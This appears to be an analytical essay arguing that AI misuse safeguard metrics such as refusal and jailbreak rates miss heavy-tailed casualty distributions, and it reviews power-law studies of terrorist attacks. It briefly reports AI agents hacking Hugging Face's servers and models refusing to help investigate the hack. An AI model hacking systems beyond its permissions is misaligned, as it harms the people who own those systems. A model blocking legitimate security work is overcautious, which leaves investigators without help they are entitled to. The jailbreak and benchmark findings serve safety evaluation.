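# Heavy-tailed casualties and the measurement of AI misuse safeguards

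## What safeguard figures count, and what they leave out

An AI misuse safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from helping someone cause serious harm. Developers and outside testers mostly describe safeguards with rates and counts, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the share of attempts to trick it that succeed, and the number of accounts a company has banned. These figures don't reflect how unevenly deaths are distributed across deliberate attacks. Most attacks kill few people or nobody and a small number kill very many, so a large share of expected deaths can come from rare attacks. A safeguard that halves the number of attacks may halve the expected deaths or barely reduce them, depending on which attacks it stops.

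A developer might report that its safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests. Even if this also meant 95% fewer attacks, which is a strong assumption, the figure would not show how many deaths the safeguards prevented. In a hypothetical year, 20 attacks would succeed without safeguards. Nineteen would kill two people each and one would kill 962, for a total of 1,000 deaths. Stopping 95% of these attacks could mean stopping the 19 small ones, which would reduce deaths by 3.8%, to 962. It could also mean stopping the large one and 18 of the small ones, which would reduce deaths by 99.8%, to two.

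The quantity at stake is expected annual casualties, the yearly rate of successful attacks multiplied by their mean severity, where severity is the number of deaths one successful attack causes:

expected annual casualties = rate × mean severity

In the invented year, the rate is 20 attacks and the mean severity is 50. Stopping the 19 small attacks cuts the rate to 1 and raises the mean severity to 962. A frequency-based measure counts all events equally, whatever their severity, so it can at best give the rate.

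### From a request to a death

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It lists safeguards that work at different points. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests. They run classifiers, programs that score traffic for signs of harm, and restrict users who repeatedly trigger them. They can limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and they protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering such safeguards so that the failure of one does limited damage.

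Refusal rates, jailbreak success rates, counts of banned accounts and incident counts all leave out the number of people killed. Refusal rates and jailbreak success rates describe whether a model answers a request. That request may be one of hundreds in a misuse attempt, which is an effort by a person or group to cause serious harm with help from an AI system. An attempt may also include months of work that involves no computer. Counts of banned accounts describe people or groups somewhere in the course of an attempt. Some attempts become successful attacks, which cause the intended kind of harm on any scale, and each successful attack kills some number of people. Incident counts cover the attempts and attacks that became public.

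A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should block. Testers usually report an "attack success rate". The name can mislead here, because the "attack" is on the model and success means only that the model produced a harmful answer. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with the scientific agents that developers build on top of them. With direct prompting, harmful requests succeeded against GPT-6-Luna 2.7% of the time, and the model explicitly refused 46.0% of them. For DrugAgent, which runs on the same model, the figures were 1.3% and 8.7%. The agent refused about a fifth as often but also gave harmful answers about half as often. The two rates don't add up to 100% because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers, and many of these are evasive, off the point or useless.

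A response can also refuse a request and still contain harmful content. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines filters that replace a model's response with a canned refusal, and its judges found that 259 of 5,000 responses did both. Attack success rates can also depend heavily on the type of input. In the same study, one text filter lowered the rate from 45% to 0% on text inputs but only from 60% to 59% on image inputs.

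Some refusals block people who pose no danger. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, he said, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because the work resembled an exploit attempt. In a log of refusals, the blocked investigation would look like a prevented attack.

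The 95% figure is an even weaker guide to whether safeguards will stop someone who keeps trying. If each request has a 5% chance of getting through and the chances are independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real chances are not independent. A model that refuses one wording may well refuse the next for the same reason, and the company may ban the account after a few tries, but a person who learns what works will have better odds on later tries. Developers use red teams, people who try to break the safeguards on the developer's behalf, to test how hard this is in practice. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can quantify how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". The *International AI Safety Report* records falling success rates for prompt injection, in which an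 attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. This is progress in how models respond, but its effect on deaths depends on everything that happens after the response.

Counting bans comes closer to counting people, though the match is rough. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have seen extremists split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. One banned account may therefore represent several people, and one person can also open several accounts. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to ban, so the count leaves them out. Each ban also adds one to the total, whether the account belonged to a boastful teenager or a trained cell.

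### What the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark weighs

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the London non-profit's benchmark of how models respond to terrorist requests on 1 July 2026. The main finding was that around a third of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), by the group's director, Adam Hadley, describes the method. Graders marked nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, or about 90 per model. Of these models, 23 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and four were closed, meaning users reach them only through the developer's service. The requests covered 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse in the group's taxonomy, so each kind rests on three or four responses per model. Every test was "single-shot", meaning one question and one answer, with no follow-up, jailbreak or second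 try after a refusal.

Hadley treats the results as a lower bound, which seems right for what a persistent user could extract from these models. That does not make them a lower bound on any later outcome, such as casualties.

Full refusals made up 57% of responses. Another 15% were what the group calls hedged compliance, in which the model opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies the content. DW puts the usable share more exactly at 32%. If no full refusal contained usable help, then about 11% of responses neither refused nor helped, so again the harmful share can't be worked out from the refusal rate alone.

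The pooled figure also depends on how the testers wrote the requests. They wrote each one in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. Changing only the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that in the benchmark's second edition, in October 2026, a self-declared terrorist got a usable response in just under 2% of cases and a self-declared safety researcher in 16.9%. The second edition used different questions and many more models, so the drop from 17% to 2% is not a trend. Despite this low overall rate, LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that 24 models gave at least one complete answer to a user who had plainly stated an intention to cause mass harm.

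The subject of a request affects whether models refuse it as much as the wording does. Models refused about 80% of the July requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. A tester who asked more about explosives and less about knives would have reported a higher refusal rate for the same models. Refusal rates were similarly low for knives and improvised chemical weapons, although the two differ enormously in how many people they could kill.

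Uplift is how much using AI increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. Hadley uses the word more narrowly, to mean what a model provides beyond what a person could assemble from public sources. To measure this, the group ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded the difference. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the public baseline, and nine produced content that the group judged accurate and actionable.

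All of this is uplift in information, and people disagree about whether it leads to uplift in attacks. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that models may give a would-be attacker more information faster but are unlikely to make an attack more successful. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but no large increase in the total number of attacks. Hadley answers this kind of objection by arguing that, for a person radicalising alone, small increments of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange. Tests made up of single questions cannot settle the disagreement, because they don't measure the effect of a long exchange.

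Tech Against Terrorism wrote in July that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" and that what matters is the severity of the assistance. The October edition builds severity into the scoring. A model's score reflects how consistently it refuses, with heavier weights for graver subjects, and a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject fails the model whatever its average, as CBS News explains. This improves on a plain refusal rate, which would barely change if a model gave one such answer among hundreds of refusals. Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, had earlier objected to binary safe/unsafe labels and used 3,840 prompts to grade how severe a model's extremist content is.

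But "severity" in these benchmarks describes a text or a topic. To estimate expected casualties from a topic's weight, an analyst would need to know how many people with harmful intent ask such questions in a year, what share of them could turn an answer into an attack, how many would have managed without it, and how many people such attacks kill. The benchmarks cannot provide any of these figures, because researchers wrote the requests and nobody tried to act on the answers. According to the October report, as described by CBS News, the test shows whether a model gives users what they ask for, not whether anyone could use the answer.

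Tech Against Terrorism also keeps an incident tracker, which sits near the end of the chain. By July it listed over 30 publicly known cases in which an AI tool had given practical help with terrorism, extremist violence or mass killing, linked to more than 70 deaths. These links don't show that the AI tools caused the deaths, since some of the attackers might have killed as many people without a chatbot. The deaths are also unevenly spread across cases. The group's July report cites a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which The National says killed at least a dozen people. If the tracker's total includes it, one case out of some thirty accounts for about a sixth of the deaths. An incident count would give that bombing the same weight as a May 2025 attack in Finland, in which a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT to write a manifesto stabbed classmates at school.

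Hadley notes that arrests and prosecutions lag behind conduct by months or years and include only cases that lead to charges. Also, if the attacks that matter most happen once in several decades, a tracker covering a few years will probably contain none of them, and its average will understate the danger.

### The argument that frequency figures mislead

Measures based on attack frequency might still be decent guides to deaths. If a safeguard stopped every attack with the same probability, the average number of deaths per attack would not change, and expected deaths would fall in proportion to the attack rate, however unevenly deaths were spread across attacks. These measures can mislead when a safeguard is selective, meaning that it blocks attacks of different severity, or different attackers, at different rates. The conclusion that a large fall in attacks goes with a small fall in expected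 deaths depends on four premises, any of which could be false.

1. Severity is heavy-tailed. The probability of a very large death toll falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does in a power law, so that rare attacks can carry much of the average. If death tolls clustered around a typical value, ignoring size would cost little.

2. The largest attacks come from capable attackers. Skill, money and organisation have to account for much of the difference between an attack that kills two people and one that kills hundreds. If luck or the choice of target accounts for most of it, stopping amateurs also removes some of the worst outcomes.

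3. Safeguards mainly stop the less capable. A refusal can end the project of someone who depended on the model for a missing step, while a trained group may find a jailbreak or do the step itself. The premise would fail if the most destructive projects needed the most help from a model, and so ran into its safeguards most often.

4. Blocked attackers do not change the picture. Some people who meet a refusal give up. Others turn to another weapon or another model, including open-weight models whose safeguards someone has removed; two of these in the July benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests, as Tech Against Terrorism reports. The premise holds if such moves leave the balance between small and large attacks roughly as it was. If a block instead pushes capable attackers towards methods that kill fewer people, the safeguard lowers severity as well as frequency, and a blocking rate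 could understate its value.

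## Heavy tails and how much of the harm they hold

Adult height has a thin tail, meaning that people cluster around a typical value and nobody is very far from it. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, so the tallest was less than five times as tall as the shortest.

Deaths in terrorist attacks vary far more. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 attacks since 1968 that killed at least one person. The mean was 4.35 deaths, but the largest attack, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, more than 600 times the mean and about 7% of all deaths in the data. To illustrate this spread, they imagined a country where heights followed a power law with roughly the real American average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall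 as the tallest person on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 cm tall.

The two kinds of quantity also reach large totals in different ways. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that if two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two randomly chosen people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it.

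A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large events falls more slowly than it would under any exponential distribution. If deaths per attack followed an exponential distribution, every additional ten deaths would divide the probability of an attack at least that deadly by the same factor. Attacks a hundred times the average size would then be practically impossible, whereas under a heavy-tailed distribution they are only rare.

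### Power laws and distributions that resemble them

The power law, also known as the Pareto distribution, is the standard example of a heavy tail. Its density at severity x is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α)

and the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−a), where a = α − 1

Here x_min is the smallest severity at which the law holds. Most real quantities follow a power law only above a minimum, if at all. The density exponent α and the tail exponent a describe the same distribution and always differ by one, but researchers use the letter α for both. Newman uses it for the density exponent and Taleb for the tail exponent, so an α of 2.4 in Newman's notation is an α of 1.4 in Taleb's. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail in either notation.

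With α = 2.4, doubling the severity divides the chance of reaching it by about 2.6, both from 5 deaths to 10 and from 5,000 to 10,000. If the power law starts at one death, the mean is 3.5 deaths. An exponential distribution with the same minimum and mean is similar at low severities, with a 1 in 37 chance of at least 10 deaths, compared with 1 in 25 under the power law. The chance of at least 100 deaths is 1 in 630 under the power law and less than one in a hundred quadrillion under the exponential. Taleb's point about pairs also applies here. If two attacks kill 1,000 people in total, 999 deaths in the first and one in the second is about 570,000 times as likely under this power law as 500 in each.

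Two other distributions can look much like a power law in a limited set of data:

log-normal: p(x) ∝ (1/x) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²)

stretched exponential: p(x) ∝ x^(β−1) × exp(−λx^β), with β below 1

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Both distributions are heavy-tailed but eventually fall faster than any power law. Clauset and Woodard (2013) point out in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* that they can still track a power law over a finite range.

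On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the density of a power law is a straight line with slope −α. A log-normal bends downwards, but its slope steepens by only 2.3/σ² for each tenfold increase in severity, or about 0.26 when σ is 3. Suppose an analyst counts only attacks that kill at least 30 people, and compares a power law with α = 2.4 to a log-normal with σ = 3 whose slope at 30 deaths is also −2.4. In a record of 500 such attacks, the power law predicts 0.8 attacks with 3,000 deaths or more and the log-normal predicts 0.2. One record is not enough to distinguish the two. For attacks with three million deaths or more, however, the log-normal gives a probability about 3,000 times smaller.

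Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. At that sample size, their statistical test could not reject a power law for any of them, although two came from other distributions. They warn that distributions that fit the available data equally well can lead to very different conclusions about rare, large events. A good fit to past attacks is therefore weak evidence about attacks much larger than any in the record.

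### When the mean and variance are finite

The mean of a power law depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as death tolls rise. If we divide severity into tenfold bands (1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on), each band contributes 10^(2−α) times as much to the mean as the one below it.

With α = 2.4 that factor is about 0.4, so the contributions shrink and their sum settles at a finite value. With α = 2 every band contributes the same amount and the sum never settles. Below 2, the larger bands contribute more than the smaller ones. The mean is therefore infinite when α is at or below 2. Above 2 it is

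mean = x_min × (α − 1) / (α − 2)

The variance averages squared severities, which gives large attacks more weight, so it needs a lighter tail than the mean does to be finite. Newman shows that the variance is infinite when α ≤ 3. In terms of the tail exponent a, the mean is infinite when a ≤ 1 and the variance is infinite when a ≤ 2.

When α is above 2 and at most 3, average severity is well defined, but the usual margin of error for it is undefined, because the standard formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations, and the underlying standard deviation is infinite. The standard deviation calculated from any actual record is still finite. For the 9,101 attacks it was 31.58 deaths, seven times the mean. If the tail follows a power law with α in this range, that figure mostly reflects the few largest attacks so far and will tend to grow as the record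 gets longer.

### The share of deaths in the largest attacks

For a power law with a finite mean, a short derivation gives the share of all expected deaths that comes from the largest attacks. The most severe fraction p of attacks consists of those above the severity x at which (x/x_min)^(−a) = p. Solving for x gives

x = x_min × p^(−1/a)

Attacks above any severity x account for a fraction (x/x_min)^(1−a) of expected deaths. Putting the value of x for the top fraction p into this expression gives

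share of harm in the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

Newman derives the same result for wealth, writing the exponent as (α − 2)/(α − 1). He calculates that with α = 2.1, roughly the value for the fortunes of the richest Americans, the richest 20% of people would hold about 86% of the money.

With α = 2.4, the exponent in the formula is 0.286. The top 1% of attacks then holds about 27% of expected deaths and the top 10% holds about 52%. The result is sensitive to α, especially as α approaches 2:

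| α | a | Top 10% of attacks | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

Lowering α from 2.4 to 2.1 raises the share of harm caused by the top 1% of attacks from a large minority to about two-thirds. It is easy to misestimate α by that much with a small data set. These shares are also long-run values for a power law with no upper limit, and the share in any one year or decade can be quite different.

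### Infinite means and a finite population

At α = 2 or below the formula no longer works, because the total it divides by is infinite. Actual deaths are still finite, since no attack can kill more people than there are. Newman explains that the average of any actual set of observations is also finite, but varies so much from one set to the next that it is a poor guide to what another set would show.

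With α = 1.93, the average also fails to settle as observations accumulate. The typical size of the largest of n events grows as n^(1/(α − 1)). At this α, doubling the number of attacks more than doubles the size of the largest one, so the largest attack keeps raising the average however long the record becomes. With α = 2.4, doubling the number of attacks makes the largest one only about 1.6 times as big, and its effect on the average gradually fades.

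A limit on possible deaths makes the mean finite for any α, but when α is below 2 the mean then depends heavily on where the limit is. Clauset and Woodard fitted an α of 1.93, with a minimum of one death, to attacks whose perpetrators and targets came from different countries. For a power law that stops at a cap H, with a minimum of 1, the mean is very nearly

(α − 1) / (2 − α) × (H^(2−α) − 1)

The table compares the result for α = 1.93 with the mean for α = 2.4 under the same caps.

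| Largest possible death toll | Mean severity, α = 1.93 | Mean severity, α = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 1 million | 22 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion | 43 | 3.5 |

With α = 2.4 the cap barely matters. With α = 1.93, raising it from 10,000 deaths to a billion multiplies expected casualties by about 3.6, though the rate of attacks stays the same. The whole increase comes from attacks that kill more than 10,000 people, which are about one in 5,200 under the higher cap. Records of past attacks contain little or nothing about events of that size. Choosing a cap is therefore mostly a judgement about what weapons could do and who could use them, which cannot be made from the death tolls alone. World population is a safe upper limit for any attack, but far too high for most methods of killing.

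Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied this problem in wars. They collected 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties each from the past two millennia and scaled the death tolls to today's population. The fitted tail implied an infinite mean. They set the upper limit on deaths at the world population, then 7.2 billion, and applied a logarithmic transformation that leaves ordinary values almost unchanged but stretches those near the limit towards infinity. They could then fit a power-law tail to the transformed data and convert the result back into a finite mean.

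For conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated a mean of 36.9 million, about twice the 17.7 million average of the conflicts in the data. At other thresholds the ratio ranged from about 1.9 to 2.9. Raising the limit to 9 billion increased the estimate only to 40.4 million, so the exact population figure has little effect. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that the fitted tail continues far beyond the observed conflicts, none of which killed more than 19% of the people then alive. If something limits wars well before they threaten everyone, the true mean is lower.

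### Why past averages usually run low

Under a heavy tail, the average of past attacks, like the average of a short incident tracker, usually underestimates mean severity because most records miss the rarest, deadliest attacks. In Taleb's example of an "80/20" power law, where the top fifth of cases holds about four-fifths of the total, 92% of observations fall below the true mean.

The cap calculation can show how large the error may be. Suppose severity follows the power law with α = 1.93 and a cap of one billion, which makes the true mean 43 deaths. If an analyst has a complete record of 1,000 attacks, there is an 83% chance that none of them killed more than 10,000 people. The record then looks the same as it would if the cap were 10,000, and its expected average is about 12 deaths. In the other 17% of cases, at least one attack killed more than 10,000 people, and the expected average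 is about 190.

The sample mean is unbiased, since its average across all possible records is the true mean of 43. But an analyst has only one record, which will probably understate the mean by a factor of three or more. When a very large attack occurs, the estimate jumps and may then be far too high. With α = 2.4 the error is smaller, because much more of the mean comes from attacks that occur often enough to observe.

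Collecting more data helps only slowly. Ten times as many attacks would cut the chance of seeing no attack with more than 10,000 deaths from 83% to about 15%, but that would take ten times as many years at the same rate of attacks, and the causes of attacks could change in the meantime. Fitting a distribution to the tail, as Cirillo and Taleb did, uses the limited data better than a plain average does. But the answer then depends on the fitted distribution, whose shape is uncertain far beyond the data.

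### Heavy tails that do not dominate

Severity is heavy-tailed when probability falls slowly at very large values. How much of the expected harm comes from those values depends on the whole distribution, so a heavy tail does not by itself mean that the worst attacks cause nearly all expected deaths.

The log-normal is a clear example. It always belongs to the heavy-tailed family, but Taleb describes it as thin-tailed in practice when its variance is low and as very heavy-tailed when its variance is high. With σ = 0.5, the top 1% of cases holds only about 3% of the total, compared with about 6% for an exponential starting at zero, which is not heavy-tailed. With σ = 2 the share is 37%, and with σ = 3 it is 75%. All of these log-normals have a finite mean and variance, so finding that severity is log-normal rather than a power law would not by itself be reassuring.

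The share of expected deaths that comes from large attacks varies just as much among power laws. If α is 2.4 and the law starts at one death, attacks that kill fewer than ten people account for 60% of expected deaths, and attacks that kill more than 1,000 account for about 6%. If α is 1.93 and deaths per attack are capped at a billion, attacks that kill more than 1,000 people account for 81% of expected deaths, and attacks that kill more than a million account for about half. With the same α but a cap of 10,000, the share from attacks that kill more than 1,000 falls to 31%.

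The invented year of 20 attacks, in which one attack caused 96% of the deaths, was therefore an extreme case. An uncapped power law would need an α of about 2.01 for the deadliest 5% of attacks to cause 96% of deaths in the long run. At an α of 2.4, the deadliest 5% cause 42% of expected deaths, which is still a large share for one attack in 20, but the other 19 cause more than half.

The tail is also not limited to one kind of attack. With α = 2.4 and a minimum of one death, the top 1% begins at about 27 deaths, a toll that a bombing or a mass shooting can reach. To show that one class of events, such as biological attacks, accounts for most of the expected harm, an analyst needs separate estimates of how often those events occur and how many people they kill. The analyst can't get these estimates from the exponent for all attacks combined.

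## What the record of terrorist attacks shows about severity

The exponents 2.4 and 1.93 in the worked examples come from research on one family of terrorism records. Clauset and colleagues published the first fits in 2007, and Clauset and Woodard extended them in 2013. A power law fits these records well for attacks that killed between about ten and a few hundred people. Very few attacks killed more than that, so any claim about larger attacks depends on the assumption that the same curve continues.

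### Fitting a curve to deaths per attack

Clauset and colleagues used a database from the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT), an American body that had taken it over from the research institute RAND. The database covers terrorism, defined roughly as violence meant to create fear for political purposes. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so 11 September 2001 appears as three attacks. By June 2006 the database held about 28,445 attacks in 187 countries, including the 9,101 deadly ones.

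Fitting a power law means estimating both α and the starting point x_min. Drawing the best straight line through the data on logarithmic axes, a common shortcut, gives biased values of α. Clauset and colleagues instead tried many values of x_min. For each one, they found the α that made the attacks at or above it most probable, then measured the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). They kept the x_min with the smallest gap. For deaths, this gave x_min = 12 and α = 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. Only 547 attacks, or 6% of the deadly ones, killed at least 12 people.

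They concluded that the largest attacks are not outliers, because one distribution fits both them and the smaller ones. They also inferred that severe attacks need no qualitatively different explanation. That is a bigger step, because several different processes can produce death tolls that fit a single distribution. They grant that large attacks may well differ from small ones in how people carry them out.

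Political scientists had built a regression model that uses a country's institutions, income, past attacks and similar factors to predict how many attacks it suffers. Clauset and colleagues applied the same factors to the number of deaths in each deadly attack. Almost none of the factors had a detectable effect, and the highest prediction was below 10 deaths, while the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people. In this model at least, the conditions that make attacks frequent do little to predict how deadly they will be.

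To explain the power law, the authors proposed what they call a toy model. Suppose the potential death toll of a plot grows exponentially with planning time, at rate g, while the chance that it survives arrests, accidents and second thoughts falls exponentially, at rate s. The attacks that go ahead then follow a power law with

α = 1 + s/g

If the state has a slight advantage, s is a little larger than g and α is a little above 2. The paper describes the model's assumptions as unrealistic. But if the model is roughly right, better policing or easier planning would change α. The model also has an upper limit on potential severity, which depends on the weapon, the target and the attackers' resources, and the power law would not hold beyond that limit.

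### The chance of an attack the size of 11 September

Clauset and Woodard had a later version of the database, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They estimated an exceedance probability, which is the chance that at least one event in a stated period reaches a stated severity. Here the period was those 40 years and the severity was the 2,749 deaths in New York. They worked as follows:

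1. They removed the New York attack, so that it could not influence the fit. The largest remaining attack was the truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people.
2. They chose the start of the tail with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method and got 10 deaths. Above that, α was 2.4 ± 0.1. A goodness-of-fit test gave p = 0.40, so the deviations from a power law were no larger than chance would often produce.
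3. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples. Each is a random draw from the real attacks, with replacement, so some attacks appear several times and others not at all. They refitted the curve to each sample.
4. For each fitted curve they calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more, and averaged the results.

The chance can be roughly calculated from the 994 attacks in the data that killed at least 10 people. Under the power law, each has a chance of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 0.00038, of killing at least 2,749 people. The expected number of such attacks is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

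They repeated the full procedure with a stretched exponential and a log-normal tail.

| Tail model | Start of tail | Chance, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | re-estimated in each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

The data could not show which model was right. The 2007 paper had rejected a log-normal, but for attacks with more than 10 deaths, a likelihood-ratio test found no significant difference between the power law and either alternative. Clauset and Woodard had decided to call the New York attack statistically unlikely if its estimated chance was below about 1%. All the estimates are far above that, so the attack was not an outlier under any of these models. The choice of model does affect expected casualties, however. If the rate is constant,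 a 35% chance over 40 years means one such attack about every 94 years, and an 11% chance means one about every 340 years.

The estimates also depend on where the tail starts. If the power law with α = 2.4 began at one death, it would put only 4.0% of attacks at 10 deaths or more, but the actual figure is 7.5%. The estimated chance of a New York-sized attack would fall to 18%. Worked examples that start the law at one death, including several in the previous section, therefore understate the share of large attacks by almost half. In about 15% of the bootstrap samples, the tail started at four or five deaths and α averaged 2.21.

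Clauset and Woodard checked their result against the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism. It contains 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007, including a 1994 massacre in Rwanda with 1,180 deaths. The best fit for attacks with at least 39 deaths was α = 2.91 ± 0.22, which is a lighter tail, but the estimated chance of a New York-sized attack was higher, at 53% (interval 12% to 85%). This database has almost three times as many deadly attacks, and many of its bootstrap samples gave an α near 2.4. The power law also fitted less well, perhaps because sources often round death tolls to 10, 20 or 100.

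These differences in α greatly change the share of harm that comes from the largest attacks. If deaths per attack follow a power law from 10 upwards, attacks that kill 1,000 or more people account for 40% of the expected deaths from all attacks in that range when α is 2.2, 16% when it is 2.4 and less than 2% when it is 2.9.

### International attacks and types of weapon

The estimated tail also differs between parts of the record. International attacks, which gave the α of 1.93 (± 0.04), make up 12% of the data. For these, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 47% chance of a New York-sized attack. In practice, "international" means every attack before 1998, because until then the database mainly covered attacks that crossed borders. The lower exponent could therefore reflect the period, the way RAND recorded attacks, or international terrorism itself.

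The 47% estimate for international attacks is also higher than the 35% for all attacks. Both can't be right, because the full set includes the international attacks. Clauset and Woodard point out that the intervals overlap. The choice of x_min leads to an even wider gap for developed countries, where the estimated chance was 3% when the algorithm chose x_min and 23% when they fixed it at 10 deaths.

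For weapons, the two papers measured different things. The 2007 exponents describe people killed *or injured*, while the 2013 probabilities concern deaths.

| Weapon | Attacks that killed or injured anyone, to June 2006 | α, killed plus injured | Chance of an attack with 2,749 deaths, 1968–2007 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.52 | 37% (17–77%) |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.37 | 12% (2–32%) |
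| Fire | 133 | 1.9 | 14% (1–34%) |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 | 0.9% (0.1–2.1%) |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 | 2.3% (0–8.5%) |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 2.17 | 5.5% (0–24%) |

Explosives have one of the lighter tails but the highest chance of a very large attack, because there are so many bombings. Fitting each weapon separately and combining the results raised the overall chance to 56%. One weakness of the method is that the fitted curves contain no physical limit on deaths. The curve for knives gives a chance of nearly 1% that one attack kills 2,749 people, though it is hard to see how that could happen.

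### Disputes over the tail

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six responses to the 2013 paper, all under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. They came from Reich and Porter (2013), Mohler (2013), White (2013), Gill (2013), Schoenberg (2013) and Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013).

Reich and Porter refitted the data with the generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case but can also have a thin tail or an upper limit. Statisticians often use it for extremes because it approximates the upper tail of many distributions above a high enough threshold. With a threshold of 10 deaths, which left 853 attacks, the estimated chance of a New York-sized attack was 9%. With a threshold of 50, which left 102 attacks, it was 1%. With a threshold of 100, which left 33, it was practically zero because the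 fitted tail was no longer heavy. A standard diagnostic plot suggested that a threshold of 10 was too low.

Reich and Porter compare the problem to forecasting extreme rainfall in the southern United States. Most of it comes from tropical storms, so thousands of records of ordinary thunderstorms might not be much help in predicting it. They similarly question whether all 853 attacks are comparable to those of 11 September.

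Mohler found a similar problem in the bombings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method depends mostly on the fit in the middle of the tail, where most of the data are, and the single power law clearly fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. When he fitted two power laws joined at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as the New York attack fell from 37% to about 4%. However, he chose the joining point by eye, only 43 attacks lay above it, and the statistical test favoured his version only at p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Schoenberg suggested a tapered Pareto, a power law that eventually falls exponentially and that seismologists use for earthquakes. He did not fit it, but thought it might make the New York attack an outlier.

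Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in their *Rejoinder* that raising the threshold also shrinks the sample, so a flexible model can fit noise, and that a simple power law gives some protection against this. This is a good answer to the fit above 100 deaths, which used only 33 attacks, none of which killed many more than 500 people. Reich and Porter's own interval for the shape of the tail in that fit still included a heavy tail. The reply is a weaker answer to the fit above 50 deaths, which used 102 attacks and still gave only 1%.

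They also argued that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only tail model with published mechanisms for large terrorist attacks. The 2007 toy model gives this argument limited support because it includes a ceiling on severity. With that ceiling, the power law would stop holding at some point, which the model does not specify.

Whether the New York attack was an outlier matters less for expected casualties than it may seem. Such attacks are possible either way, because one happened. If it was an outlier, though, an analyst could not estimate their rate from the record of smaller attacks and would need another method.

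### Pooling, independence and change over time

Gill objected to treating such varied violence as draws from one distribution, because the database covers 40 years and includes some events that he would call war crimes. He also showed that the distributions of death tolls in four data sets have visibly different shapes. White thought that different processes may produce different levels and types of terrorism. Mohler calculated that if α = 2.4, the deadliest attack in such a record has a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than about 37,000. If attacks with knives and guns cannot kill that many people, one curve does not describe every type of attack.

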